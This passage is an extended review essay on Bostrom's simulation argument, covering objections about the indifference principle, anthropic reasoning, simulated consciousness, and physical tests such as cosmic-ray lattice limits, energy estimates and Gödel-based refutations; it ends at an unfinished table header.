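If each civilisation that runs simulations runs a million of them, fewer than 1% of people are simulated only when *f* × *p* is below about one in 100 million. That requires *f* or *p* to be very small, which gives the first two alternatives. If neither is very small, nearly everyone is simulated.

*f* and *p* are guesses about civilisations nobody has observed, like the last few factors in the Drake equation, and multiplying best guesses is just as misleading here. Suppose there is a 99% chance that no civilisation ever runs an ancestor simulation, and a 1% chance that *f* × *p* is 0.01. The average of *f* × *p* is then 0.0001, as in the worked example. But nobody is simulated in the first case and almost everyone is in the second, so the average share of people who are simulated is about 1%. The 99%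 in the worked example applies only to someone confident that *f* and *p* are each about 0.01.

One could try to show that *p* is practically zero. In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris argues that civilisations have reason not to run simulations, because their own simulators might respond by shutting them down. In *The Simulation Argument*, an annotated bibliography of the debate, Bostrom replies that nearly every civilisation would have to be this cautious. If even a tiny fraction of them valued simulations more than their own safety, or if a few members ignored everyone else's wishes, most people like us could still be simulated. Hart made the same reply to people who thought aliens might all prefer to stay at home.

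### From a share to a credence

Bostrom needs his "bland indifference principle" to get from the share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated to how confident we should be that we are simulated. The principle is that someone who knows this share, and has no other information about whether they are simulated, should adopt it as their credence. For example, if the share is 99%, they should be 99% confident that they are simulated.

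Bostrom defended it with an analogy, which Birch (2012) explains in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*. Suppose that 60% of people carry a certain sequence of junk DNA with no noticeable effect. Someone who has never had a genetic test should be 60% confident of carrying it. Bostrom thinks the same reasoning applies to whether we are simulated, as long as we can't predict any difference between the experiences of simulated and non-simulated people.

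Some people object that the simulations may all lie in the future, so we could belong to the original history before them. The podcaster Joe Rogan raised this objection when he interviewed Bostrom in 2019. Bostrom agrees that we could, but points out that simulated people would also seem to be living before anyone had built a simulation, so if everyone guessed that they came first, almost all of them would be wrong.

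The same reasoning would apply to other things advanced civilisations might make in large numbers. Bostrom considers the possibility that someone made the Earth habitable and seeded it with life. By analogy, either civilisations like ours almost never become able to do this, or they almost never choose to, or we almost certainly live on such a planet. But this version needs more assumptions, including that inhabitants could not tell from studying their planet that it had been seeded. We also know roughly how old the universe is, and there may not have been time for many earlier civilisations to seed planets.

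### Starting from what we think we know

In the seventeenth century René Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything, and later philosophers imagined a brain in a vat that receives false sensations from a computer. Philosophers use these stories to challenge people to prove that they are not deceived. Bostrom instead starts by assuming that the world is roughly as it seems, and uses physics and engineering to estimate what future computers could do. He says that if only a tiny share of people were simulated, we could not be quite certain that we weren't among them, but we would have no reason to take the idea seriously.

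Godfrey-Smith (2023) likewise stresses that our own picture of the world is supposed to make us doubt our ordinary beliefs. He says it is a different matter if the discussion returns to "Who knows? Something weird might be going on". That argument is also much weaker, since it amounts to the appeal to ignorance that Locke rejected.

### A woman who stubbed her toe

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, accepts Bostrom's reasoning up to the indifference principle. He imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. She can be fairly sure that nobody else has had quite that experience.

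Weatherson then invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. If 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are also sumans, because hardly anyone has had the experience. The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. If she applies the indifference principle to both questions, she should be about 90% confident that she is simulated and equally confident that she is a suman. But she knows that she has had the experience, so she can be a suman only if she is human, which means the two claims cannot both be true.

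The natural response is that "suman" is a contrived category that the principle should not cover. Weatherson answers that no purely formal rule will exclude "suman" and keep "simulated", because each can be defined in terms of the other. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom says Weatherson misread the principle and did not answer the arguments for it. According to Birch, Bostrom accepts that the principle applies only before a person takes their other evidence into account.

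The puzzle about sumans is not a very strong objection by itself, because we could invent a similar word for the junk DNA, and it would still be sensible to be 60% confident of carrying it. Weatherson has a stronger objection when he asks why we should think our experiences are equally likely whether or not we are simulated. Lacking a reason to think they are more likely in one case does not give us a reason to think they are equally likely in both. Geneticists can check that junk DNA has no effect on anyone's experiences, whereas nobody can check which people simulators prefer to simulate.

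Bostrom suggests that simulators might be most interested in famous people and leave the others unconscious. That would give someone like Elon Musk an extra reason to suspect that he is simulated, and obscure people a reason to think that they are not. Suppose that 99% of people are simulated, but that obscure lives are 1,000 times less common among simulated people than among the rest. The odds that an obscure person is simulated then fall from 99:1 to 99:1,000, a probability of about 9%.

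Weatherson also suggests that our evidence may include more than how things seem to us. Someone who sees a dagger arguably has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one. If my evidence includes the effect of light on my eyes, and a simulated person has no eyes, then my evidence shows that I am not simulated. A simulated person could sincerely make the same argument and be wrong. This does not refute Weatherson, who accepts that people can be mistaken about what their evidence is, but it makes his suggestion much less reassuring. He concludes only that it is reasonable to be very confident of being human even if most people are simulated, and that it may also be reasonable not to be. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, defends a version of the simulation argument and offers only a tentative reply to Weatherson's suggestion.

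### Trusting some evidence and not the rest

Everything we know about the limits of computers comes from studying the world around us. If that world might be simulated, it is unclear why we should trust what we have learned from it. Birch makes this objection precise by listing three claims that cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computers.
- Our evidence does not favour either answer about whether we are simulated, so it does not even support the claim that we have real human hands.
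- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the physical limits of computers.

Bostrom needs the first claim to estimate how many simulations there could be, and the second to apply the indifference principle. He therefore has to reject the third and say that we know more about planet-sized computers than about our own hands.

Bostrom replies that at least one of his three alternatives is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the argument works as before. If we are, the third alternative is true.

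Birch had already considered this reply and argued that it proves too little. If I am simulated, it does not follow that most people are, because my simulators might have needed a computer the size of a galaxy just to simulate me. He changes the DNA example to match. Suppose I hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only people who don't carry it can rely on being told the true figure. I no longer know whether to believe the 60%, so I can't use it to decide how confident to be that I carry the sequence. The computers we see also don't set a minimum for the power of the real ones, because giving a single observer the impression of a powerful computer would take far less power than simulating a working one.

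This is a good reply to Bostrom, who cannot derive a definite credence from "either we are or we aren't". It is weaker if most simulations are faithful ancestor simulations, which would copy the simulators' own past, including its physics, so that the people in them would have roughly correct beliefs about computers. Birch agrees that Bostrom's argument could be rescued if simulated people were as well informed about computing as everyone else, but sees no reason to expect it. An interest in history among the simulators would be one reason. But Bostrom also allows that simulators might create worlds quite unlike their own, and his argument hardly covers those.

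### A mistake in the formula

The formula for the share of simulated people cancels *H*, the average number of people in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Cancelling *H* is correct only if the civilisations that run simulations have histories about as populous as those of other civilisations. Bostrom and Kulczycki reported in 2011 that nobody had noticed this condition in the eight years since the original paper.

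Suppose that ten civilisations become posthuman after a billion people have lived in each, and that each runs 1,000 ancestor simulations. An eleventh civilisation never becomes posthuman, but 10 million billion people (10¹⁶) live in it. Here *f* is 10/11, *p* is 1 and *N* is 1,000, so the formula puts the share of simulated people at 99.9%. The true share is 0.1%, because the simulations contain only 10 trillion people. All three of Bostrom's alternatives would be false in this universe, although his argument concludes that at least one must be true.

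Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that civilisations which don't run simulations have, on average, no more than a million times as many people in their histories as those which do. If civilisations that run simulations had about 100 billion people each, those that don't would need to average more than 100 million billion to break this assumption. A population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total. With this assumption, they show that at least 99% of people are simulated, or at least 99% of civilisations never become posthuman, or at most 1% of posthuman civilisations run large numbers of simulations. For these thresholds, a "large" number has to be about a trillion simulations per civilisation. If a planet-sized computer took 16 millionths of a second per simulation, it could run that many in about six months.

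The other repair is to consider only people at our own point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first processor to run at 1 megahertz. Any history with such a processor and enough births contains exactly one person ranked billionth, however many people live in it. If most of these histories are simulated, most people with that rank are too, so differences in total population no longer matter.

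Wehr (2017) found errors in both repairs when he tried to write them out in formal logic. He corrected the errors, but thinks the corrected arguments are much less impressive than the original seemed, because the earlier versions had benefited from vague phrases such as "extremely unlikely". His complaint about vagueness is fair. If *N* is a million, half of all people are unsimulated when one civilisation in 1,000 becomes posthuman and one in 1,000 of those runs simulations. Some people might not call either of those chances "close to zero".

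### Odds of about fifty-fifty

In 2016 Musk said that the chance we are in base reality, the level that is not simulated, was one in billions. David Kipping objected that this assumes Bostrom's first two alternatives are false. In 2020 he calculated the odds without that assumption, as Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reports.

Kipping combined the first two alternatives, since both result in no simulations. He gave this hypothesis and its rival, that there are simulations, a prior probability of 50% each. He then considered the fact that we have not created any conscious simulations ourselves. This was certain if there are no simulations and still very likely if there are, because each simulation has only part of its parent's computing power, and most would have too little to run conscious simulations of their own. If 99% of realities under the second hypothesis create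 none, our credence that we are simulated falls from 50% to 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%, which slightly favours base reality.

Scientific American quotes Bostrom's objection that the choice of priors is "rather shaky". Dividing credence equally among his three alternatives would give each a third, and other divisions would give other answers. He is right, and Kipping's answer is essentially the 50% prior he started with. Bostrom's indifference principle is easier to defend because it divides credence among people in a population whose make-up is known, whereas Kipping divides it between two theories we know very little about. Kipping himself thinks that Ockham's razor should lower the probability of the simulation hypothesis below 50%, and he doubts that the hypothesis is testable.

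He also predicted that if we ever created conscious simulations, we would become almost certain that we were simulated, because we could then rule out the hypothesis that no such simulations exist. Thomas urges caution about this inference, which would fail if simulated civilisations seldom created simulations of their own. Bostrom thinks that quite possible, since simulators could stop them before they used too much computing power. Suppose that every civilisation able to run simulations runs a million, and that only one simulated civilisation in 10 million ever becomes able to. About 90% of the civilisations able to run simulations would then be in base reality, so our success would be good evidence that we were not simulated.

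### Whether simulated people would be conscious

If a computer cannot be conscious whatever program it runs, no one in an ancestor simulation is conscious, and since we are conscious, we are not in one. This possibility works like a fourth alternative. Someone who puts a combined 70% on Bostrom's first two alternatives has 30% left for being simulated. If they also think there is a 50% chance that computers can be conscious, and the two judgements are independent, their probability of being simulated falls to 15%.

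In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that calling something a simulation does not show that it lacks consciousness. They are replying to the common objection that a simulated storm does not make the computer wet. Numbers in a computer might represent a brain only because a programmer reads them that way. But a computer might also have internal states that affect one another as the parts of a brain do, so that disturbing one would change the rest in the same way. If consciousness depends on that organisation, then anything organised that way is conscious. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have shown that consciousness does depend on it, but they conclude that critics have to say what a simulation lacks.

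Bostrom's argument assumes that minds could run on any suitable material, including computers, and some critics give reasons to doubt this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so a computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still lack the right physical structure. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, argue that only a living body that maintains itself can have experiences. They are right that Bostrom's assumption is not a scientific finding. But their own conclusion depends on a theory in which experience is a basic feature of the world and living bodies are how it appears from outside, and that theory is at least as debatable as the assumption they reject.

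Barry Dainton has argued that we may be living simulated lives even if computers can't be conscious. For example, biological brains could be connected to a simulated world. Chalmers (2024) discusses this possibility with Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that there are many humanlike simulations of any kind. Chalmers asks whether a brain has to be warmed and jolted around to have bodily experiences, or only has to represent warmth and motion. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that the scrapes, pains and tangled limbs of a skateboard crash reach the brain as sensory inputs, but notes that these come from a wide range of sensors all over the body. Simulators would have to supply all these inputs, and they would also need a living brain for every inhabitant. A planet-sized computer could not produce trillions of living brains, so *N* would be far smaller.

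### Whether a share is a probability

If a jar holds 100 marbles and 43 are red, the share of red marbles is 43%. Adlam and Barandes (2026) point out in *Against Many Worlds* that this share becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a way that favours neither colour. Their main target is an interpretation of quantum theory in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, but they think the problem extends to the simulation hypothesis. Nothing drew me at random from all the people who exist, inside and outside simulations. On this view, even if 99% of them are simulated, I need not be 99% confident that I am.

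Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend such probabilities without assuming that anything was drawn. In their example, a game show contestant can reasonably give each of three doors a one-third probability of hiding the prize without believing that anyone chose the door at random. This does not fully answer Adlam and Barandes, who deny that our case involved any process comparable to somebody putting the prize behind a door. But their view creates a serious problem for cosmology. Bostrom notes that if the universe is large enough, every possible observation is made by somebody. Cosmologists then cannot test a theory against what we see unless they can say that some observations are more typical than others. Adlam and Barandes accept that their argument also causes trouble for theories of many universes.

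Even people who accept these probabilities disagree about how to assign them, and the choice can change the answer greatly. On the self-sampling assumption, I should reason as if I were chosen at random from all the people who exist. On the self-indication assumption, I should also favour theories on which more people exist, because I would have had more chances to exist if they were true. In the earlier example, there is a 1% chance that *f* × *p* is 0.01 and a 99% chance that there are no simulations, and *N* is a million. The probability that I am simulated is about 1% on the first assumption but rises to about 99% on the second, because the theory with simulations has about 10,000 times as many people.

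Brewer and colleagues object that the self-indication assumption, used alone, leads people to strongly prefer crowded universes merely because they are crowded. Their own method removes this preference and would give about 1% in this example. That seems more sensible, since it is odd to become nearly certain of a theory that started at 1% when the only observation favouring it is that one exists.

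On some theories of the universe, random fluctuations in the very distant future will produce vast numbers of short-lived brains, including some with experiences like ours. If these outnumber both ordinary and simulated people, the indifference principle seems to imply that we are probably among them. The philosopher Lyle Crawford concluded that this reasoning must be flawed. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom answers that we should instead reject those theories of the universe, as most cosmologists now do. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a more radical proposal in *Realism about the external world*. Müller defends the view that even a complete description of the universe from outside would not settle what someone inside it should expect to experience.

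### Whether a simulated world would be real

The central claim of David Chalmers's book *Reality+* is that virtual reality is genuine reality. He thinks that if we live in a simulation, trees and tables still exist and we are right about most of their properties, although they are ultimately made of computation. He therefore rejects the common view that the simulation hypothesis means nothing around us is real.

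This view, which Chalmers calls simulation realism, separates the simulation hypothesis from scepticism about the world in general. He explains in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that we could know a great deal about the world around us even if we cannot know that we are not in a simulation. The view also answers the objection that life in a simulation would be worthless because it would be an illusion. It weakens Birch's complaint about hands too, since I could know that I have hands without knowing what they are ultimately made of. But I would still have to guess how powerful computers outside the simulation are.

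The word "real" therefore has two meanings here. It can mean that something exists, or that it belongs to base reality. If we live in a simulation, and Chalmers is right, the two meanings come apart:

| | Exists | Belongs to base reality |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes | No |
| Vulcan | No | No |
| The computer running the simulation | Yes | Yes, unless it is simulated too |

Bostrom agrees that saying a simulated world isn't "really real" clarifies nothing. It would be one part of reality, along with the computer, the civilisation that built it and perhaps many other simulations. The philosopher Terence Horgan disagrees with Chalmers and holds that the experiences of someone in a simulation would be systematically false. He would therefore change the first answer for Neptune to "No", but he and Chalmers could still agree about whether the computer exists and how probable that is.

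## Attempts to test or refute the simulation hypothesis

Bostrom estimated the probability that we live in a simulation without looking for evidence of a computer running it. Several physicists have since proposed ways to detect such a computer, and others have claimed that no such computer can exist. Some of their colleagues think the question lies outside science.

### The charge of pseudoscience

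The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has called the simulation hypothesis "pseudoscience", according to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article in a newsletter by advocates of the hypothesis. She gave the example of weather, which climate models can't follow at scales below about 10 kilometres, so computing a whole world in detail looks hopeless. But if that is right, it is evidence against the hypothesis, which then can't also be untestable unless the two complaints are about different versions of it.

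In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that when people ask whether he believes he lives in one, he asks whether they mean a simulation he could learn about by examining the world. If they do, he wants to hear the evidence, and if they don't, he ranks the question very low among his worries. Chalmers, who was on a panel with him, replied that the question has an answer even if the inhabitants can never find it. If we ran a simulation, we would know that the people in it were simulated, whether or not they could tell. Aaronson would grant only that such a question is "pre-meaningful", his word for questions he neither accepts nor dismisses until somebody explains what they mean. Chalmers seems right that the question has an answer, but Aaronson is right that the answer would give the inhabitants no reason to expect one observation over another.

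Bostrom argues that the simulation hypothesis is testable. For example, simulators could make a window pop up in front of us with a message saying that we live in a simulation. He considers people's reports of glitches much weaker evidence. Some people would hallucinate, misremember or lie about them in any world, and simulators capable of creating conscious people could probably repair a fault or edit the witness's memory. Reports of glitches are therefore about as likely whether or not we live in a simulation.

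Bostrom's better answer is that evidence about the other two alternatives in his argument changes the probability that we live in a simulation. If we discovered a hazard that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation, early extinction would become more probable and a simulation less so. If we came close to technological maturity without finding such a hazard, early extinction would become less probable.

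Suppose someone gives each alternative a third of their credence and thinks such safe progress is ten times less probable if civilisations nearly always die out early. The middle column of results shows how their credences change. But if simulators stopped nine out of ten civilisations before this stage to save computing power, safe progress would be ten times less probable inside a simulation too. The last column shows the credences in that case.

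| Alternative | Before | After, if simulators don't interfere | After, if they stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations die out early | 33.3% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Advanced civilisations run few simulations | 33.3% | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| We live in a simulation | 33.3% | 47.6% | 8.3% |

Bostrom is right that evidence can bear on the simulation hypothesis, but the same observation can raise or lower its probability depending on what the simulators are like, so we would have to know something about them to interpret it. Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment could settle which alternative is true, and thinks it would probably be unwise to run one that could.

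*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) suggests gathering indirect evidence by building simulated universes and observing them. If intelligent beings evolved there and had no wish to simulate universes, this would be some reason to think that we don't live in a simulation. The proposal requires a complete understanding of physical law, and several of the possible outcomes would be inconclusive. Successfully running the experiment would also show that simulated intelligent beings are possible, which might well matter more than what those beings wanted.

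### Looking for a grid

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, proposed a more direct test. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. These simulated universes are only a few femtometres across, and their points are about a tenth of a femtometre apart. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, slightly more than the radius of a proton.

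Doubling the width of a simulated universe multiplies the computation required by about 32, and halving the distance between grid points multiplies it by 64. But computers have improved for decades, and Beane and colleagues extrapolated the trend to simulations large enough to hold a cell and then a person. They asked what somebody living on such a grid might notice.

1. A moving particle behaves like a wave, and the more energy it has, the shorter the wave.
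2. A grid can't carry waves much shorter than the distance between its points, so particles on it have a highest possible energy.
3. The points of a cubic grid are spaced differently along the edges of the cubes than along the diagonals, so the highest energy depends on direction. The formula that Beane and colleagues give for particles such as photons makes it about 1.5 times higher along the long diagonal than along an edge.
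4. A long wave spans so many points that the grid makes almost no difference to it. Only the most energetic particles would show the effect.

The most energetic particles we know of are cosmic rays, mostly protons and heavier nuclei from space. Ordinary physics already limits the energy of protons that reach us from far away. According to Vidal and colleagues, protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts lose energy by colliding with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers do see far fewer cosmic rays at the highest energies. A coarse grid would have cut them off at lower energies than astronomers observe, so Beane and colleagues concluded that the grid points can be no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres apart, roughly a trillionth of the size of a proton.

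This limit comes from the energies of cosmic rays, and their directions would provide a further test. If the spacing were close to the limit, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid were much finer, collisions with the background radiation would stop the protons before the grid could, leaving little pattern to see. An even spread of directions would therefore rule out only spacings close to the present limit. Much finer grids are possible, since that limit is about 60 million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail.

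Beane and colleagues also looked at the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Its measured magnetism differed slightly from the theoretical prediction of the time. A grid could have caused the difference, but only if it were thousands of times coarser than cosmic ray observations allow.

Bostrom objects that physicists already use improved grids without these faults, and that more advanced simulators would surely do the same. Beane and colleagues partly agree. They expect only the very earliest universe simulations to be as crude as the one they considered, but an improved grid would still have a maximum energy. Bostrom's more damaging objection is that covering the observable universe with a uniform grid would be absurdly wasteful. Even at the coarsest spacing that cosmic rays allow, the grid would need more than 10¹⁶¹ points.

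A positive result would also be hard to interpret. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that a grid is not the only possible cause of uneven directions. Space might have a natural grain, or an unknown field might make some directions differ from others. They also mention the possibility, which nobody can currently test, that the cosmological constant, a number in the equations for the expanding universe, is a rounding error by simulators who meant it to be zero. Both effects could have natural explanations, and a person who already thought simulators improbable would reasonably prefer those.

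### Two arguments from quantum physics

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) assume that simulators would save effort as game designers do, by working out details only when a player could observe them. They propose several variations on the double-slit experiment. Particles that pass one at a time through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, but the stripes disappear if detectors register which slit each particle went through. Campbell and colleagues suggest leaving the detectors on without recording what they register. If the simulation responds only to information people could obtain, the stripes should return.

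In another version, experimenters save the slit data and the screen data on separate USB drives. They destroy half of the slit drives at random before anyone looks at the screen data. The test succeeds if stripes appear only in the screen data whose matching slit drives were destroyed.

Standard quantum theory predicts no stripes in either experiment, whatever people do with the data, because the particle has already interacted with the detector. The 2017 paper proposes the experiments but does not carry them out. A result without stripes would count against simulators who follow this particular rule, but not against simulators who make every measurement agree with quantum theory. Stripes would be astonishing, but they would also support an old proposal that consciousness affects quantum measurements, which does not require the universe to be simulated.

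Also in 2017, some news reports said scientists had proved that we are not living in a simulation. Bostrom traces these reports to Ringel and Kovrizhin's *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017), a paper about a method called quantum Monte Carlo. In this method, a computer calculates how a quantum system behaves by sampling its possible arrangements at random, choosing some more often than others according to their weights. This works well if all the weights are positive, as probabilities are. For some systems, certain weights are negative or complex numbers, so the contributions largely cancel and the computer needs an enormous number of samples to calculate the remainder. Physicists call this the sign problem.

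Physicists can sometimes make all of a system's weights positive by changing how they describe the system. Ringel and Kovrizhin argued that, for certain unusual states of matter, no change of description that only combines neighbouring parts of the system can do this. They did not consider other kinds of change or prove that every other method on an ordinary computer must fail.

According to Simulism, a preprint proved that the memory needed to simulate a few hundred electrons would take more atoms than the observable universe contains. The preprint's main text has no such calculation and never mentions a simulated universe. The figure reflects a more general fact about quantum theory, which is that an ordinary computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers to store the exact state of 300 particles with two possible states each. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰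 atoms. A quantum computer could hold the same state in 300 quantum bits. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the measurements.

### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks how much energy a simulation would need on any kind of computer. He starts from the principle that information is physical. Erasing one bit from memory releases a minimum amount of heat, which is smaller if the computer is colder. A computer that never erased anything could avoid releasing this heat, but Vazza argues that simulators would have to erase bits to correct errors.

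To find the number of bits, he uses a limit from the physics of black holes on how much information a region can hold. The limit is proportional to the region's radius multiplied by the energy inside it. He then calculates the energy needed for three simulations on a computer at about −270°C, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background.

| Simulation | Finest detail | Information | Energy to store it | Comparison |
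|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth in full detail | Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules | Converting more than 100,000 Suns entirely into energy |
| Low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules | What the Sun gives off in two minutes |

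The simulators would need a similar amount again at every step of the simulation. They could not even begin to simulate the visible universe.

The figures for full detail are probably far too high, because a region could hold much more information than anyone would need to describe its contents. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so Vazza's full-detail Earth allows nearly 10²⁵ bits for each atom. He acknowledges that he needed only about 10¹⁷ bits in earlier work to describe how the large-scale pattern of galaxies changes, but he thinks a simulation without errors at any scale would need vastly more.

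For the low-resolution Earth, Vazza asked how coarse a simulation could be without contradicting any experiment. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, arrive from other galaxies and pass straight through the planet, though detectors catch a few. He argues that a simulation would need a resolution of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres all the way through the Earth, because the most energetic neutrino detected so far had such a short wavelength.

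An advanced civilisation might be able to store that much information, but processing it would take too long. A neutrino crosses the smallest distance in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second would take more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza calculates that even a black hole, which seems to be the fastest computer known physics allows, would need between about 1.3 million and 100 million years for each simulated second. At the faster rate, a computer that had been running since the Big Bang would have simulated less than three hours.

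People inside a slow simulation would not notice that it was slow, so a moderate delay is no objection to the hypothesis. Vazza also tries time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest time measured directly. Each simulated second would then take up to about three hours, and a simulated century about a million years. Patient simulators could accept that delay, but Vazza considers the power supply impossible even in this case.

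Vazza makes clear that all these calculations assume the simulators' physics is like ours. He also generated a million imaginary universes in which the speed of light, the strength of gravity and four other constants varied over 40 powers of ten. In some of them, the simulators could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on roughly the output of a nuclear power station. He doesn't examine whether any of these universes could contain life. If the simulators' laws were entirely different, he thinks we could learn nothing about them, much as conscious creatures in the video game *Pac-Man* would never guess that gravity exists.

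Aaronson notes that a computer has to fit inside its own universe, so anyone running a complete simulation of our universe would presumably live in a larger one and would not be our descendants. Bostrom's argument began with simulations that our descendants might run, so it depends on those simulations leaving a great deal out.

### Computing only what people notice

Bostrom replies that critics like Vazza miss the point, because simulators need only give the people inside the simulation convincing experiences. He had already written in 2003, in a passage that Simulism quotes, that simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

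This reply works well against the argument from neutrinos. The simulators could produce the flash in the detector without following the neutrino through the Earth in steps of 10⁻³² seconds. Neutrino physicists already do something similar on ordinary computers by calculating the chance that a neutrino gets through the rock.

Vazza and Bostrom make very different assumptions about what a simulation must compute. Vazza's low-resolution Earth includes all the rock under our feet and, with one operation per bit at each step, would take about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second. Bostrom counted only brains, and his upper estimate for every human brain in history was about 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations in total. The number of operations needed for a convincing world probably lies somewhere between.

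A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how a program could keep its answers consistent without simulating everything. This is difficult because people compare measurements, keep records for centuries and build machines that depend on microscopic details. Bostrom made an exception for such machines in 2003. A simulated computer chip, for instance, has to give the right answers, so the simulators must do at least that much calculation themselves. He suggested that they could fix other inconsistencies by editing people's memories or rerunning that part from a saved copy.

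Vazza thinks that simulating a world shared by many people "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they start doing experiments. He doesn't calculate how quickly, and Simulism fairly objects that this is what the two sides disagree about. He accepts that physics sets no obvious limit on a simulation of one person's experiences. In a footnote, he adds that a shared world might also be feasible if all the scientists in it were unconscious characters who reported fake measurements.

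Bostrom described partial simulations in 2003, before any of these tests, so he did not retreat to them because a test failed. Editing memories therefore differs from the excuses made for Sagan's dragon, although it may sound like them. But partial simulations have the same drawback as the final dragon, since no experiment can count for or against simulators who correct anything we might notice.

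### From Gödel's theorem to the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, go further than Vazza. They conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation", however powerful the computer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A final theory of physics would consist of a list of basic principles, or axioms, and mechanical rules for deriving their consequences. It would be free of contradictions and able to express arithmetic.
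2. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable, and cannot prove that it is itself free of contradictions.
3. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define what makes its own statements true.
4. Gregory Chaitin proved that it cannot settle certain questions about complexity beyond a fixed limit.
5. Some truths about the universe are therefore beyond any mechanical derivation.
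6. A complete account of the universe must include something extra that picks out these truths. Faizal and colleagues call it an external truth predicate and hold that it exists in nature, as the curved geometry of general relativity does.
7. A computer can only follow mechanical rules, so a simulation would leave this extra part out. The universe therefore can't be a simulation.

The theorems of Gödel and Tarski are well established, but Faizal and colleagues overstate Chaitin's. His theorem is that the theory can't prove, for any particular number, that the number's complexity exceeds the limit. They take it to mean that the theory can't decide any statement whose complexity exceeds the limit. However, the statement that a particular random number with a trillion digits is equal to itself is enormously complex but trivial to prove.

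A bigger problem is the claim that nature must contain the truths the theory can't prove. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers this claim with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next turn if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead on the next turn.

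These rules are enough to build a working computer out of patterns of cells. As a result, some questions about the game are undecidable, such as whether a pattern will ever settle down. No single procedure can answer such a question for every starting pattern. But a cheap laptop can still run the game, because working out the next turn only requires counting neighbours, not predicting whether the pattern will settle down.

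If intelligent beings lived in a large enough Game of Life, they could make the same argument as Faizal and colleagues. They could write down the rules of their world, prove that some truths about it could not be derived mechanically, and wrongly conclude that no computer could be running it.

Redden concludes that Faizal and colleagues would need evidence of hypercomputation, a physical process that does something no ordinary computer can do even with unlimited time. Nature would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Redden is right that nobody has found such a process, but he rules it out too quickly by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what mechanical procedures can compute. Whether physics obeys the same limit is the question in dispute.

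The physics examples that Faizal and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. They cite a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether an energy gap separates its lowest energy level from the next, but that proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. A real piece of material is finite, and a large enough computer could in principle calculate its energy levels. Aaronson thinks the deepest results about quantum gravity, including the limit on information that Vazza uses, suggest that a computer could in principle simulate the universe.

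Even hypercomputation would not rule out simulators. In 2024, before Faizal and colleagues published their argument, Aaronson pointed out that a universe with uncomputable physics could be simulated by a computer in a larger universe whose physics was also uncomputable. "What, after all, is the halting problem to God?" he asked, referring to the best-known undecidable problem, whether a given program will ever stop.

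Faizal and colleagues have since defended their argument, but not against Redden. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) praised their work and asked them to make clear that the universe does not depend on human minds to recognise unprovable truths. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed in a reply in the same journal. They wrote that unprovable truths belong to nature just as solutions of Einstein's equations do, whether or not anyone discovers them. The only alternative they consider is that reality is inconsistent.

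The Game of Life shows that a system can follow mechanical rules and never contradict itself even though no fixed set of axioms can prove every truth about it. Those truths do not depend on human minds, so the clarification Khan asked for does not help against Redden's objection.

### Which simulations the results exclude

These results tell against particular ways of simulating a world.

| Version of the hypothesis | Relevant work | What it shows |
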